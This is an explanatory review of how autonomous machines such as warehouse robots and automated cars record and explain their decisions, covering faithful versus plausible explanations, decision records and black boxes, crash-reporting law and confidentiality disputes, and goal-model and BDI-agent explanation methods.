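# How autonomous machines record and explain their decisions, and how those reasons are tied to safety requirements

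## Decisions, reasons and safety requirements in machines that act on the physical world

A cyber-physical system, such as a driverless car, an insulin pump, a warehouse robot or a power grid, uses software to sense and move things in the physical world. For a long time, engineers wrote the rules this software used to choose its actions, so anyone who wondered why a machine had braked could eventually find the rule. Many newer machines instead use a learned controller, which is software, usually a neural network, trained on data to choose actions. A neural network passes its input through layers of arithmetic, and training sets the numerical weights in those layers, often hundreds of millions or more. The network contains no written rule such as "brake for people" that someone could look up. Operators, accident investigators and regulators still want to know why the machine acted as it did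 and whether its safety rules permitted the action.

### Sensing, planning and acting

The software in such a machine runs in a loop. Sensors take measurements, and perception software turns them into an estimate of the surroundings ("obstacle 4 m ahead"). A planner picks an action based on that estimate and a goal, and actuators such as motors and brakes carry it out. The sensors then measure the changed surroundings and the loop repeats, usually many times a second.

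Where learned software sits in this loop matters a good deal for explanation. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026), a paper on requirements for machine learning, uses the example of an automated braking system in which a trained detector looks for pedestrians in camera images. A controller with ordinary deterministic logic brakes if the detector reports a pedestrian within a set distance. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) recommends a similar division for robots in nuclear plants, in which neural networks do only narrow jobs, such as classifying what a camera sees, and a component that reasons with explicit logical statements chooses the next waypoint.

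Other designs hand the choice itself to the network. In driving, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, describe a range that runs from separate perception, prediction and planning modules, through single networks that turn images into actions, to vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA is a neural network that takes in images and text and outputs both text and a physical action, such as a planned path. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, a review by the founder of the company STATE16, writes the general case as

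$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o_{\le t}, g)$$

Here the network π, with weights θ, computes a probability distribution over actions from all observations *o* up to time *t* and the goal *g*, and the action *a* is sampled from that distribution. No term in the formula represents a reason. When the car with the deterministic brake controller stops, an engineer can tell from the code that the detector reported a pedestrian within range, and then only has to examine why the detector did so. A network that maps images directly to a path has no such intermediate result for the engineer to read.

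The running example is an invented warehouse robot with a learned planner of this second sort. It travels at 1.5 m/s along an aisle where people may step out from behind racks. One of its requirements, SR-1, is that the robot must always be able to stop within the clearance it can rely on. That clearance may be much shorter than the free space its sensors detect, because the end of a rack hides anyone behind it and a map may be an hour old. In a similar example from Or, a robot moving at 1.2 m/s needs 0.95 m to stop, based on its speed, reaction delay, braking and a margin, but an obstruction has cut its reliable clearance to 0.8 m. The robot should not execute the planner's command, even though the command suits the task.

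### How a hazard becomes a requirement

A safety requirement is a condition the system must meet, which engineers derive from an analysis of what could cause harm. Markus Borg, a researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, described the car industry's usual procedure in *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)*, a seminar report edited by Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel (2019). Engineers list the hazards, meaning system states that might lead to an accident. They assess how probable, acceptable and controllable each hazard is, look for its root causes, and then write requirements that should keep the system safe even when things go wrong. For the warehouse robot, the list would include "moving fast past a blind rack end". The root causes might be excessive speed, a stale map, worn brakes or a person the cameras missed, all of which affect whether the robot meets SR-1.

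Large systems need more layers of requirements. *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017), a collection of short workshop papers, describes the process under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. Engineers turn hazards into safety goals, refine the goals into functional and then technical requirements, and break these down into requirements on particular software and hardware. A trace link is a recorded connection between a requirement and whatever implements, tests or satisfies it. Engineers use these links to build the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. The evidence may be test results, mathematical proofs about a model of the system, or expert opinion.

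Keeping trace links up to date is tedious, but there is some evidence that the links help programmers. In an experiment that Patrick Mäder reports in the same collection, 71 people carried out programming tasks on existing projects, half of the tasks with trace links and half without. With the links, they worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions. However, the experiment only covered links to code that a person could read.

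### The problem as Gerasimou and Borg put it

In a two-page statement for the same 2019 seminar, held at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, Simos Gerasimou of the University of York argued that engineers apply existing assurance methods mostly at design time. They use these methods to produce requirements and then allocate the requirements to parts of the system, but the resulting assurance case remains incomplete because some of the uncertainty appears only in operation. He considered autonomous decision-making by AI algorithms a main source of this uncertainty. Engineers therefore had few ways to derive measurable requirements for the decision-making software or to extract traces showing that it complied. He proposed that cyber-physical systems should establish a rationale for their decisions and "link these decisions with safety requirements".

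A conventional trace link connects SR-1 to a piece of software once, during development. On the natural reading of Gerasimou's proposal, the link would instead attach to each decision, such as a command given at a particular moment in a particular aisle. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) gives a good reason to do this. A system's confidence in the assumptions behind its safety argument may drop before any explicit violation occurs. If the argument for the warehouse robot assumes good lighting and a lamp fails, the argument no longer holds for that aisle, even though nobody has been harmed. Gerasimou offered no method, but suggested that it might take the form of new hazard identification, testing or verification techniques.

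In the same report, Borg asked a related question: "what happens when a trace link from a safety requirement ends in a DNN?" (a deep neural network, one with many layers). He listed possible endpoints for the link: the source code that calls a machine-learning library, the model, its architecture, its weights, or particular examples in the training data. He suspected that assessors might want several of these. Two years earlier, in *Grand Challenges of Traceability*, he, Cristofer Englund and Boris Durán had proposed three other endpoints: a "safety cage" around the opaque component, a model of the network that a human can interpret, and the examples used for training and testing.

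Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, describe a deeper difficulty than finding the right file to point to: the applications that need a neural network are typically those whose requirements nobody can break down into low-level ones. Developers can require a network to detect pedestrians but cannot specify what each layer should compute to do so. A practical answer since then has been to link the requirements to a body of evidence about the learned component as a whole. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) starts from the system's safety requirements and has developers build a safety case for the component as they develop it. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies this process, which yields 34 pieces of safety evidence, to a learned pedestrian detector for emergency braking. This goes a fair way towards answering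 Borg but does much less to answer Gerasimou, because evidence gathered in development supports a claim about how the detector generally behaves and does not explain any one stop.

### The log, the cause, the stated reason and the justification

People who ask for "the reason" a machine did something may want a log, a cause, a stated reason or a justification. A log is a stored account of what happened. Its fuller form, the decision record, stores the inputs, internal state, options, chosen action, software version and time for one decision. The cause is whatever actually produced the decision. The stated reason is what the system puts into words or symbols for someone to read. It is part of the rationale, the set of reasons the system holds or reports for the decision. A justification is an argument that the decision was acceptable under some goal or requirement, whatever caused it.

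Philosophers make a related distinction for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone acts. Its example is a corrupt finance minister who introduces a sugar tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The tax may reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to introduce it. That was not her reason, although she would presumably cite it in public. For a neural network, one can ask what caused a decision without settling whether the network has motives.

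Each of the four can occur alone. Suppose the warehouse robot halts halfway down an aisle, and its memory holds only the camera frames, speeds and brake commands of the past minute. An engineer could replay this log without learning which feature of the images triggered the brakes. Suppose instead that glare on the lens caused the stop, but the memory was full and stored nothing. Every stop has a cause, but in this case people may never find out what it was. Now add a faulty display that shows "waiting for a person to pass" whenever the wheels stand still, even in empty aisles. This stated reason has no connection to the decision, no log to check it against and no argument that the stop was right. Finally, a safety engineer who only sees the robot halt from the far end of the aisle can justify the stop in one sentence, because a stationary robot satisfies SR-1 however little clearance it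 has. Justifying a decision to drive on would take much longer.

### Faithful, plausible and grounded

Writers often confuse three properties of a stated reason. A reason is faithful if it names what produced the decision, plausible if a person finds it convincing, and grounded if its claims about the scene are true. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished faithfulness from plausibility for language software and noted that an explanation can have either property without the other. They thought that a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst case when legal consequences depend on it, as when a judge sees a prediction of reoffending. Groundedness is also confused with faithfulness. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes researchers' use of "faithfulness" for both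 agreement with the input and agreement with the model's internal decision process.

The warehouse robot shows why all three are necessary. A worker steps out from behind a rack onto a patch of yellow hatching, and the robot stops and displays "worker ahead". The reason is grounded, because there is a worker ahead, and any onlooker would believe it. But people in the training images nearly always stood on yellow hatching, and the planner has learned to brake for the hatching, so the reason is unfaithful. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) notes that even an objectively correct explanation need not be faithful if the model reached the same conclusion by another route. The usual safeguards would not catch the fault, because SR-1 holds, the stop is easy to justify, and the logged picture shows both the worker and the paint. The fault comes to light when someone steps out where the paint has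 worn away. An engineer could find it earlier with a counterfactual test, which means changing one thing (here, removing the hatching) and observing whether the decision changes.

Small changes to the story produce other combinations.

| What set off the stop | What was in the aisle | Stated reason | Grounded | Faithful | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow hatching | Worker on hatching | "Worker ahead" | Yes | No | Yes |
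| Yellow hatching | Worker on hatching | "Floor marking ahead" | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| Coat on a hook, which the robot took for a person | Coat, no worker | "Worker ahead" | No | Yes | To a remote operator |
| Glare on the lens | Nothing | "Worker ahead" | No | No | To a remote operator |

If a machine stops because it mistakes a coat for a worker, its display should arguably say that it detected a worker, not that a worker was there. Luckcuck and colleagues imagine a nuclear rover that reports its detections this way. It tells an operator "my sensors tell me there is an obstacle ahead of me", which is still true if the obstacle turns out to be a shadow.

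Plausibility is the easiest of the three to measure, because one can simply ask people, and *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that this is one reason work on large language models has favoured it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because nobody can observe the decision process directly and the available proxies rest on different assumptions. The gap between plausibility and faithfulness has practical consequences for machines that move. Manalu and colleagues point out that when a driving model writes that it will slow down for a pedestrian, the statement implies both that the stated reason contributes to the manoeuvre and that the pedestrian is a relevant cause of it. In the four VLAs they tested, the written reasoning was only weakly coupled to the driving.

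### Who asks, and what they need

A working group at the Dagstuhl seminar defined an explanation of a behaviour for a target group as something that makes a representative member of the group understand the behaviour when they process it. Their example is a navigation system that takes a driver off the motorway and straight back on. An engineer could understand this from the raw log of traffic messages, but the log would be useless to the driver, who needs only an accident symbol on the map. The definition is sensible, but it doesn't say what counts as understanding, which the group left to psychology. A designer who tests for understanding by asking people whether they feel they understand will measure how plausible they find the explanation, not whether they understand the behaviour.

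An operator asks for an explanation while the machine is running and has to decide whether to step in, so the operator needs, above all, a brief reason backed by evidence. In an example from Luckcuck and colleagues, the operator asks a rover, "why did you go to Waypoint C instead of Waypoint B?" They suggest that the rover include a picture of the obstacle so that the operator can check the claim, but that a shorter answer may be better in an emergency.

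A passenger mostly wants reassurance and some idea of what comes next. *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems* (Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues, 2019) gives the question "Why are we leaving the highway?" The answer might be a traffic jam, the destination or an empty tank, and a passenger can't tell which from the back seat. The passenger doesn't need technical terms, but the engineer who has to repair the machine needs the detail, above all the cause. If the robot triggered by hatching gave "Worker ahead" as its reason, its engineer would be satisfied and leave the fault in place.

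Accident investigators start from the machine's log. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a draft transparency standard, sets out cumulative levels of transparency for them. At level 2, a robot logs time-stamped sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs. Level 3 adds its high-level decisions, and level 4 adds the reasons for those decisions. A logged reason may not be the real one, so an investigator has to test it against the rest of the evidence. The draft also covers lawyers and expert witnesses, who have to interpret the investigators' findings, and bystanders, who should at least be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine.

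Regulators and certifiers need a justification that covers decisions the machine has not yet made. In an example from Luckcuck and colleagues, a nuclear inspector asks a rover "why can't you go to Waypoint X?", where Waypoint X is too close to a drum of radioactive waste. The rover tries out the instruction internally and reports which rule blocks it. At the higher levels of the draft standard, certifiers also get details of where a learning system's training data came from.

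The reader of a reason may also be a program. The University of York's *Explainability* (2019), a follow-up post to the seminar by Borg, Gerasimou and two colleagues, says that software is more explainable the better an observer can understand why it made its decisions. The post adds that this observer can be a machine. The obvious example is a runtime monitor, a program that watches a running system and reports when a stated condition is broken. Fluent sentences don't help it do this. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* notes that a monitor can detect a violation only if the system exposes the relevant state to it. To check SR-1, the monitor needs the robot's speed and the clearance the robot can rely on, but a planner that turns images directly into motor commands may never compute that clearance.

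## What a deployed system records about a decision, and who may read it

Like a runtime monitor, an accident investigator can use only what the machine exposed, and anything the machine did not store is lost by the time the investigator arrives. People use "black box" for several different kinds of record, and most of them contain nothing about how the software reached its decision.

### Crash recorders, control recorders and decision records

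Many cars carry an event data recorder, usually inside the module that fires the airbags. It stores speed, throttle, braking and seat-belt status for the seconds around a crash. The US definition excludes audio and video. An investigator can learn from it, for example, that a car was travelling at 70 mph and began to brake one second before impact. If the car can drive itself, those facts don't show whether a person or the software was driving.

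Regulators therefore want automated vehicles to carry a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) as well. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, a summary of United Nations guidance, lists time-stamped events that a DSSAD must record, such as switching the automated system on or off, leaving the conditions it was designed for, and starting a fallback manoeuvre. The DSSAD also stores the vehicle's motion and sensor information around a trigger such as a collision. The transport research company TRL expects regulators to use these data to compare what the system did with what it should have done (*Preparing for UN ADS regulation*). An amendment that GlobalAutoRegs summarizes would require camera images from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it. The images may show a pedestrian in the road, but an investigator needs a decision record to tell whether the software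 detected the pedestrian.

| Record | Typical contents | What an investigator can find out | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash recorder | Speed, braking, belts and airbags around a crash | How fast the car was going and when it braked | Whether a person or the software was driving |
| Storage system for automated driving | Times of switching on, switching off and fallback; motion and sensor data around a trigger | Whether the software was in control and how the car then moved | What the software detected and which other actions it weighed |
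| Decision record | Detected objects, options, chosen action, software versions | What the software computed before it acted | Which feature of the input produced the result |

### What it takes to replay a decision

To replay a decision, an engineer feeds the stored inputs to the same software and checks whether the same action comes out. Replay is a demanding test of a record because one missing item can change the result. The previous section's formula for a learned planner includes most of what the record needs: the weights, the goal and every observation so far.

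A hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the weights file, identifies the network's weights because it changes if any weight changes. A version number such as "4.2" doesn't identify them if the company has retrained the network under the same number. If the network carries information over from earlier camera frames, the record must include that internal state or all the inputs that led to it, not just the last frame. Because the planner samples its action, the engineer also needs the random seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. Without the seed, a replay may give "slow down" where the robot stopped, even if everything else is the same.

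The formula leaves out timing, which can affect the decision. Cameras and laser scanners deliver data at different rates, and a planner typically uses the newest frame it has. If a frame arrives 5 ms late, the planner may act on the previous one. The record should therefore show when each sensor took its measurement and when the planner received it. It should also include the sensor calibration, the map, the software settings and the type of processor. Processors can round numbers differently, which occasionally changes a close decision.

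A successful replay shows that the record is complete, but it doesn't explain the decision. The engineer can then experiment on the record, for example by painting out the yellow hatching in the stored frames and running the planner again.

### Why systems keep triggers and summaries

Suppose the warehouse robot has four cameras, each producing ten 1920 × 1080-pixel colour frames a second. At three bytes per pixel, one frame takes 6.2 MB, so the cameras produce about 249 MB a second. Suppose also that the planner shrinks each frame to 448 × 448 pixels before using it, that a decision record without images takes 5 KB, and that 20 events in a 16-hour working day trigger fuller recording.

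| What the robot keeps | Rate | Per 16-hour day |
|---|---|---|
| All camera frames | 249 MB/s | 14 TB |
| All frames as the planner receives them | 24 MB/s | 1.4 TB |
| All decision records, without images | 50 KB/s | 2.9 GB |
| Planner's frames for 14 seconds around each trigger | – | 6.7 GB |

The last two rows together take up less than 10 GB, roughly 1/1,500 of the raw video. Ordinary video compression would also save a lot of space, but it changes pixel values, so the planner might choose differently in the replay.

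The drawback of this saving is that someone must decide beforehand what counts as a trigger. Collisions and emergency stops are obvious choices. But a gentle stop for yellow hatching looks like any other stop, so the robot would keep only a few kilobytes about it and overwrite the frames an engineer would need to find the fault.

Here is a sample record for one stop that did trigger full recording.

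| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and cycle | 5 October 2026, 14:32:07.412; cycle 48,211 |
| Versions | Planner weights 9f3c27; software build 4.2.1; map of 13:30 |
| Random seed | 7719 |
| Planner input | Four frames, taken 58 to 71 ms earlier; internal state from cycle 48,210 |
| Goal | Pallet bay 14 |
| Speed | 1.5 m/s |
| Separate detector | Person at 2.1 m, confidence 0.93 |
| Options and probabilities | Continue 0.06; slow down 0.17; stop 0.77 |
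| Chosen action | Stop |
| Stated reason | "Worker ahead" |
| SR-1 | Met: 1.4 m needed to stop, 1.9 m of reliable clearance |
| Outcome | Standstill after 1.2 m |

The entry for the detected person comes from a separate detector whose output the planner never uses. Everything in the record is true, but a reader would naturally conclude that the robot stopped for the worker. The hatching appears only in the stored frames.

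### Black boxes for robots

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots in 2017. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) describes it as a rugged unit, similar to an aircraft's flight data recorder, that continuously stores time-stamped sensor inputs, motor commands, internal status and the high-level decisions of the robot's AI. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest. A flight data recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's crash recorder may hold as little as 30 seconds.

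Early discussion concerned robots with an "ethical governor", a component that checks proposed actions on ethical grounds. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) claims that a record of the governor's internal states before an accident would let an investigator discover exactly why the robot decided wrongly. This is plausible if the governor works through explicit rules, because each state is then a step someone can read. A learned planner's internal state may be thousands of numbers, which are useful for replaying a decision but don't explain it by themselves. The paper leaves open which data to record, how often, how long to keep them and how to protect privacy.

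*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out a draft open standard as a basis for discussion. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) reports a staged accident with a powered frame worn on the upper body. Volunteers played the injured wearer and the witnesses. Other volunteers interviewed them and used their testimony and the black-box data to work out what had happened, why, and how to prevent it. Staging an accident is a sensible way to try out a procedure, but it can't show how often investigators would find the true cause of a real one.

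The engineering association IEEE has since finalized the draft transparency standard from the previous section and published it as IEEE 7001. It defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each of five groups. Developers can use the levels to specify a new system or assess an existing one, but the standard doesn't prescribe which level a machine must reach. The 2021 paper on the draft demonstrated both uses on fictional systems.

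The most detailed proposal for a robot's decision record is TRACE, which Temel (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, designed as four layers of software. The perception layer links each detected object to the sensor data behind it. The belief layer keeps a graph of what the robot infers from those objects, for instance that an aisle is blocked. The action layer stores the command, the alternatives, the reason for the choice and the conditions under which the robot would have chosen otherwise. The execution layer compares the intended movement with the actual one and writes the record for each cycle:

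$$\mathcal{T}_t = \langle t, \mathcal{E}_t, \mathcal{B}_t, a_t^*, \delta_t, \mathit{flags} \rangle$$

The record contains the time, the detected objects, the robot's beliefs, the chosen action with its alternatives and reasons, the deviation from the intended movement, and any warnings. In one simulated case, the robot stopped because a worker was 1.5 m away. The recorded reason was a collision risk of 0.70, and the record also showed that the robot would have slowed down instead if the worker had been at least 2 m away.

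Temel ran 500 decision cycles in a simulated warehouse and reported that the log linked 98.6% of the factors in decisions to sensor data (evidence traceability). Records existed for 99.0% of the time (temporal continuity), and the log contained the action, the alternatives and the reason for 98.1% of cycles (decision reconstructability).

The 98.1% score doesn't fit the rest of the paper. Temel writes that 23 of the 500 records were not fully reconstructable, which would make the score 95.4%. The five scenario scores behind the 98.1% include values such as 96.6%, although a yes-or-no measure over 100 cycles can only produce whole percentages. Temel also built the failures into the simulation, including cut-off reasons in 2% of cases and missing counterfactuals in 2.5%, so the score mostly reflects the failure rates he chose. He estimated the scores of the rival explanation methods from their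 design, without running them.

A more basic limit is that reconstructability measures whether the log contains a reason, not whether that reason is faithful. The robot that brakes for hatching but logs "worker ahead" would get a perfect score. TRACE also needs software that exposes its detected objects, beliefs and candidate actions, and a planner that maps images directly to a path doesn't expose them. Temel acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that investigators find the reconstructions useful, and plans studies with investigators and tests on physical robots.

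His storage estimate is a useful rough guide. At 2 to 5 KB per cycle and ten cycles a second, a robot running all day produces 1.7 to 4.2 GB, so a fleet of 100,000 would accumulate more than 30 petabytes (30 million GB) in six months. He proposes keeping everything for 24 hours, then keeping full records only for flagged decisions and summaries for the rest.

### What the law requires in late 2026

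Road vehicles have the most specific rules. By 2021, a UN regulation required the storage system in vehicles with automated lane-keeping, according to Doherty's slides for the International Telecommunication Union (2021). A new UN regulation on automated driving systems would extend the duty well beyond lane-keeping. It covers passenger and goods vehicles of all sizes and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that these vehicles must record safety-relevant data and make them available for oversight.

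This regulation is still legally a draft, although many reports describe it as adopted. The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the countries that are party to the underlying agreement six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force, in late January 2027 at the earliest. Car-part suppliers have objected to the amount of data to be stored. Their European association, CLEPA, warns in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that storing non-essential data would inflate cloud costs. The estimate for the warehouse robot supports this objection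 for continuous video, but not for short windows around triggers.

The United States belongs to a separate agreement with a parallel technical regulation. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, explains in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that each country decides how much of that text to adopt. The existing federal duty is to report crashes, under terms set out in NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Companies named in the regulator's general order must report certain crashes on public roads if an automated driving system, or a driver-assistance system that a human supervises, was active at the time or within the 30 seconds before. They have five days to report if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user was hit. For automated driving systems, the five-day limit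 also applies if a vehicle needed towing, and many lesser crashes go into monthly reports.

The agency calls the order an early-warning mechanism and plans to make it a permanent regulation. It declined to require reports of near misses, and it rejected proposals for outside verification and tamper-proof ledgers, partly because design standards fall outside a reporting scheme. A company can therefore comply fully without storing any decision records.

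The EU's AI Act has a broader logging duty. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to automatically record, throughout their lifetime, events that help to identify risks and monitor the system in use. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months. Article 12 doesn't require a record of reasons or rejected alternatives, so TRACE goes well beyond it. The duty doesn't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products and to 2 December 2027 for other high-risk systems.

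Even then, Article 12 won't apply directly to cars or aircraft. The Act leaves both to their own safety laws, and the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. Temel counts workplace robots in general as high-risk, but whether a robot is high-risk depends on what its AI does and which product law covers the robot.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning separates explanations for pilots and other users during operation from explanations for engineers, certifiers and investigators. The agency expects applicants to provide a way to record the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards. The paper is non-binding guidance and covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, not fully autonomous aircraft.

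### Who may read the record

A stored record is of little use to an investigator who can't open it or understand its format. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the draft technical regulation that the United States helped to negotiate would require an electronic interface for reading out the data, standard formats and help from the manufacturer with interpretation. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) notes that the working group on the storage system left the meaning of "readily accessible" to a later guidance document.

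The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, can read crash reports in full, but before publishing them it removes personal data and whatever the company claims as confidential business information. The electric-car news site Electrek found that Tesla files about 85% of the industry's reports on driver-assistance crashes. In virtually all of them, Tesla withholds the description of the crash, the software version and whether the car was within the system's approved operating area, which almost no other manufacturer does.

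Two fatal crashes in October 2025 show what the public can't learn when a manufacturer withholds parts of a crash report. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that in Florida and in Arizona, a Tesla Model 3 stood still in a live motorway lane until another vehicle hit it. Both drivers died. In both reports Tesla listed the driver-assistance system as "verified engaged" and the speed as zero, and withheld the same three fields. In another fatal case, Electrek could see that the system was engaged and that the car was travelling at 104 mph on a road classed as a "street", but found little to explain how both could be true. The visible fields cover roughly what a crash recorder and a record of who was in control would show. They don't establish that the software stopped the two Model 3s, because the reporting rule also covers systems that were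 active only in the 30 seconds before a crash.

In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA why it lets Tesla withhold these details. In their letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), they pointed out that the agency's chief counsel decides whether a confidentiality claim is valid. NHTSA had said in May that federal law forbids it to release confidential business information to third parties, including state governments. It added that the order limits what companies may claim as confidential and that the agency would continue to review the withheld material.

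Tesla made its general case for secrecy in a related dispute, an audit that NHTSA had opened by October 2025 because many of the company's reports had arrived months after the crashes (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025). Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) asked the agency to keep the marked parts of its response secret permanently. The company argued that disclosure would show competitors how its software works, what data its cars capture and how it investigates incidents, and that hostile readers could use the material to damage the brand.

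The argument about competitors has some merit for a list of captured signals or a method of analysis, but it is much weaker for a description of a crash on a public road, which other manufacturers routinely publish. Tesla's own conduct has also weakened the argument. Electrek reports that the company has released all 17 crash descriptions for its automated driving system, after withholding them all for most of a year. In Electrek's reading, most of those crashes were not the system's fault, so withholding the descriptions had also hidden evidence in Tesla's favour.

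Approval records, like crash records, can be kept secret. The Dutch vehicle authority approved Tesla's supervised driving system in April 2026 and, according to Popa, sealed its own safety review at Tesla's request.

Publishing the US reports in full would not explain why the two cars stood still. The withheld description is the company's own summary of the crash, which the company may write without consulting any decision record. To learn more, NHTSA would have to open an investigation and request the underlying data. It would get an answer only if the cars had stored what their software computed at the time and the data had survived the crash.

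## Systems that decide from explicit goals, rules and constraints

Some autonomous machines store their goals, rules or limits as explicit data and calculate their choices from them. Their decision records can therefore contain the reasons for those choices in the same form the machines used.

### Goal models kept at runtime

A goal model is a diagram that links a system's goals to the ways of achieving them, and each way to the qualities it helps or harms, such as safety or cost. Engineers usually leave it in the design documents. In *Self-explanation in Adaptive Systems*, Bencomo, Welsh and colleagues proposed keeping it in the running system's memory, so that the system could use it to choose between the options and to explain its choice.

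Their simplest example is a robot vacuum cleaner that can clean either at night or when the flat is empty. Night cleaning saves on energy, but someone who gets up may trip over the robot. These two concerns conflict, and the goal model alone rates the options equally. The designers choose night cleaning by adding a claim, or explicit assumption, of "No tripping hazard". Nobody can verify that claim at design time, so they split it into two assumptions the robot can monitor: the light level stays constant and nothing knocks into the robot. If someone switches on a light, the first assumption becomes false, and so does the claim that depends on it. The robot then re-evaluates the goal model and switches to cleaning when the flat is empty.

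If the owners later complain about the electricity bill, the stored steps show that the robot must avoid tripping people and could not clean at night because the occupants kept turning on lights. An ordinary debugging log would contain the same events, but a developer would have to work out which requirement they affected. The stored steps come close to what Gerasimou asked for because they link every change of behaviour to a requirement and to the assumption that failed.

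Bencomo and colleagues applied the idea to GridStix, a network of battery- and solar-powered sensors that predicted floods on the River Ribble in England. When the river was high, the nodes communicated by Wi-Fi, which used more power than Bluetooth but had kept the network better connected in the laboratory, so the goal model included the claim that Bluetooth was too risky. The real network was no longer in service, so the researchers tested the system in a simulator built from its data. Once monitoring showed that Bluetooth broke up the network no more than Wi-Fi did, the claim became false and the system switched to Bluetooth. At 30% cloud cover, the network then lasted about 250 hours instead of 180, but the switch had no benefit above roughly 40%.

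These figures are averages of three runs and measure how long the network survived, not whether anyone understood the explanation. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026), a review of 105 papers, classes the explanation method as purely conceptual. Designers also have to define all the options in advance, which is reasonable for two radio links and two cleaning times but much harder for a robot that picks a new path ten times a second.

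### Agents with beliefs, goals and plans

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that selects from plans its programmers wrote. Its beliefs are stored statements, which may be false, about itself and its surroundings. Its desires are long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. An event triggers a plan if the plan's condition matches the agent's beliefs. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) describes an arrangement in which a BDI agent makes the high-level choices of a vehicle or robot and a conventional control system carries them out.

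Another program can search these goals and conditions for reasons. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, arranges them in a tree. His example is an agent that wants coffee. The kitchen's coffee is free but poor and requires a staff card, a colleague's office has better coffee if Ann is in, and the shop sells good coffee for money. The agent fetches its own staff card and goes to the kitchen. To answer "why did you get your own card?", the algorithm works through the tree:

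1. It climbs from the action to the goal above it: the agent wanted kitchen coffee.
2. It collects the conditions that made the action possible: the agent had a card of its own, and a staff card was available.
3. It collects the conditions that ruled out other options: Ann was not in her office.
4. For each option that was available but not chosen, it adds a preference: the agent's own card over a colleague's, and the kitchen over the shop.

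Those six factors make a long answer to a question about a staff card. People usually ask such questions with an alternative in mind, such as "why your own card instead of a colleague's?" Either card gets the agent into the kitchen, so the algorithm drops the factors the two options share. The shorter, contrastive answer keeps two factors, that the agent had its own card and that it preferred to use it. Winikoff compared full and contrastive answers on 1,000 randomly generated trees and found that the median length of the contrastive answer stayed roughly constant once the full answer had more than ten factors.

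The stored trace is enough to answer questions about past choices, but not questions about future actions, such as the nuclear inspector's question in the example from Luckcuck and colleagues.

Winikoff also tested the answers on 104 people, who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Some got full answers, some got contrastive ones and some got none. Contrastive answers led to more trust than full ones, with median ratings of 3.5 against 3.0 out of 5 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. Giving an answer had no clear benefit over giving none. In two of the six scenarios, people who read a full answer were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none. Winikoff suspects that the full answers were too long or complex.

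A contrastive answer can also address the wrong alternative. In one scenario, the answer explained why the robot had used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake, so it left out that the pancake was ready to turn, and participants preferred the full version. Both systems were meant to be trustworthy, so the study can't show whether explanations help people notice a bad decision.

Explicit beliefs and plans also help engineers to check an agent before deployment. They can use a model checker, a program that explores every possible execution of another program. To prove that nothing bad ever happens, written □¬bad, they would need an accurate model of the world around the machine. Dennis and colleagues check a narrower property:

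$$\Box\, \mathbf{B}_{agent}\, \neg \mathit{bad}$$

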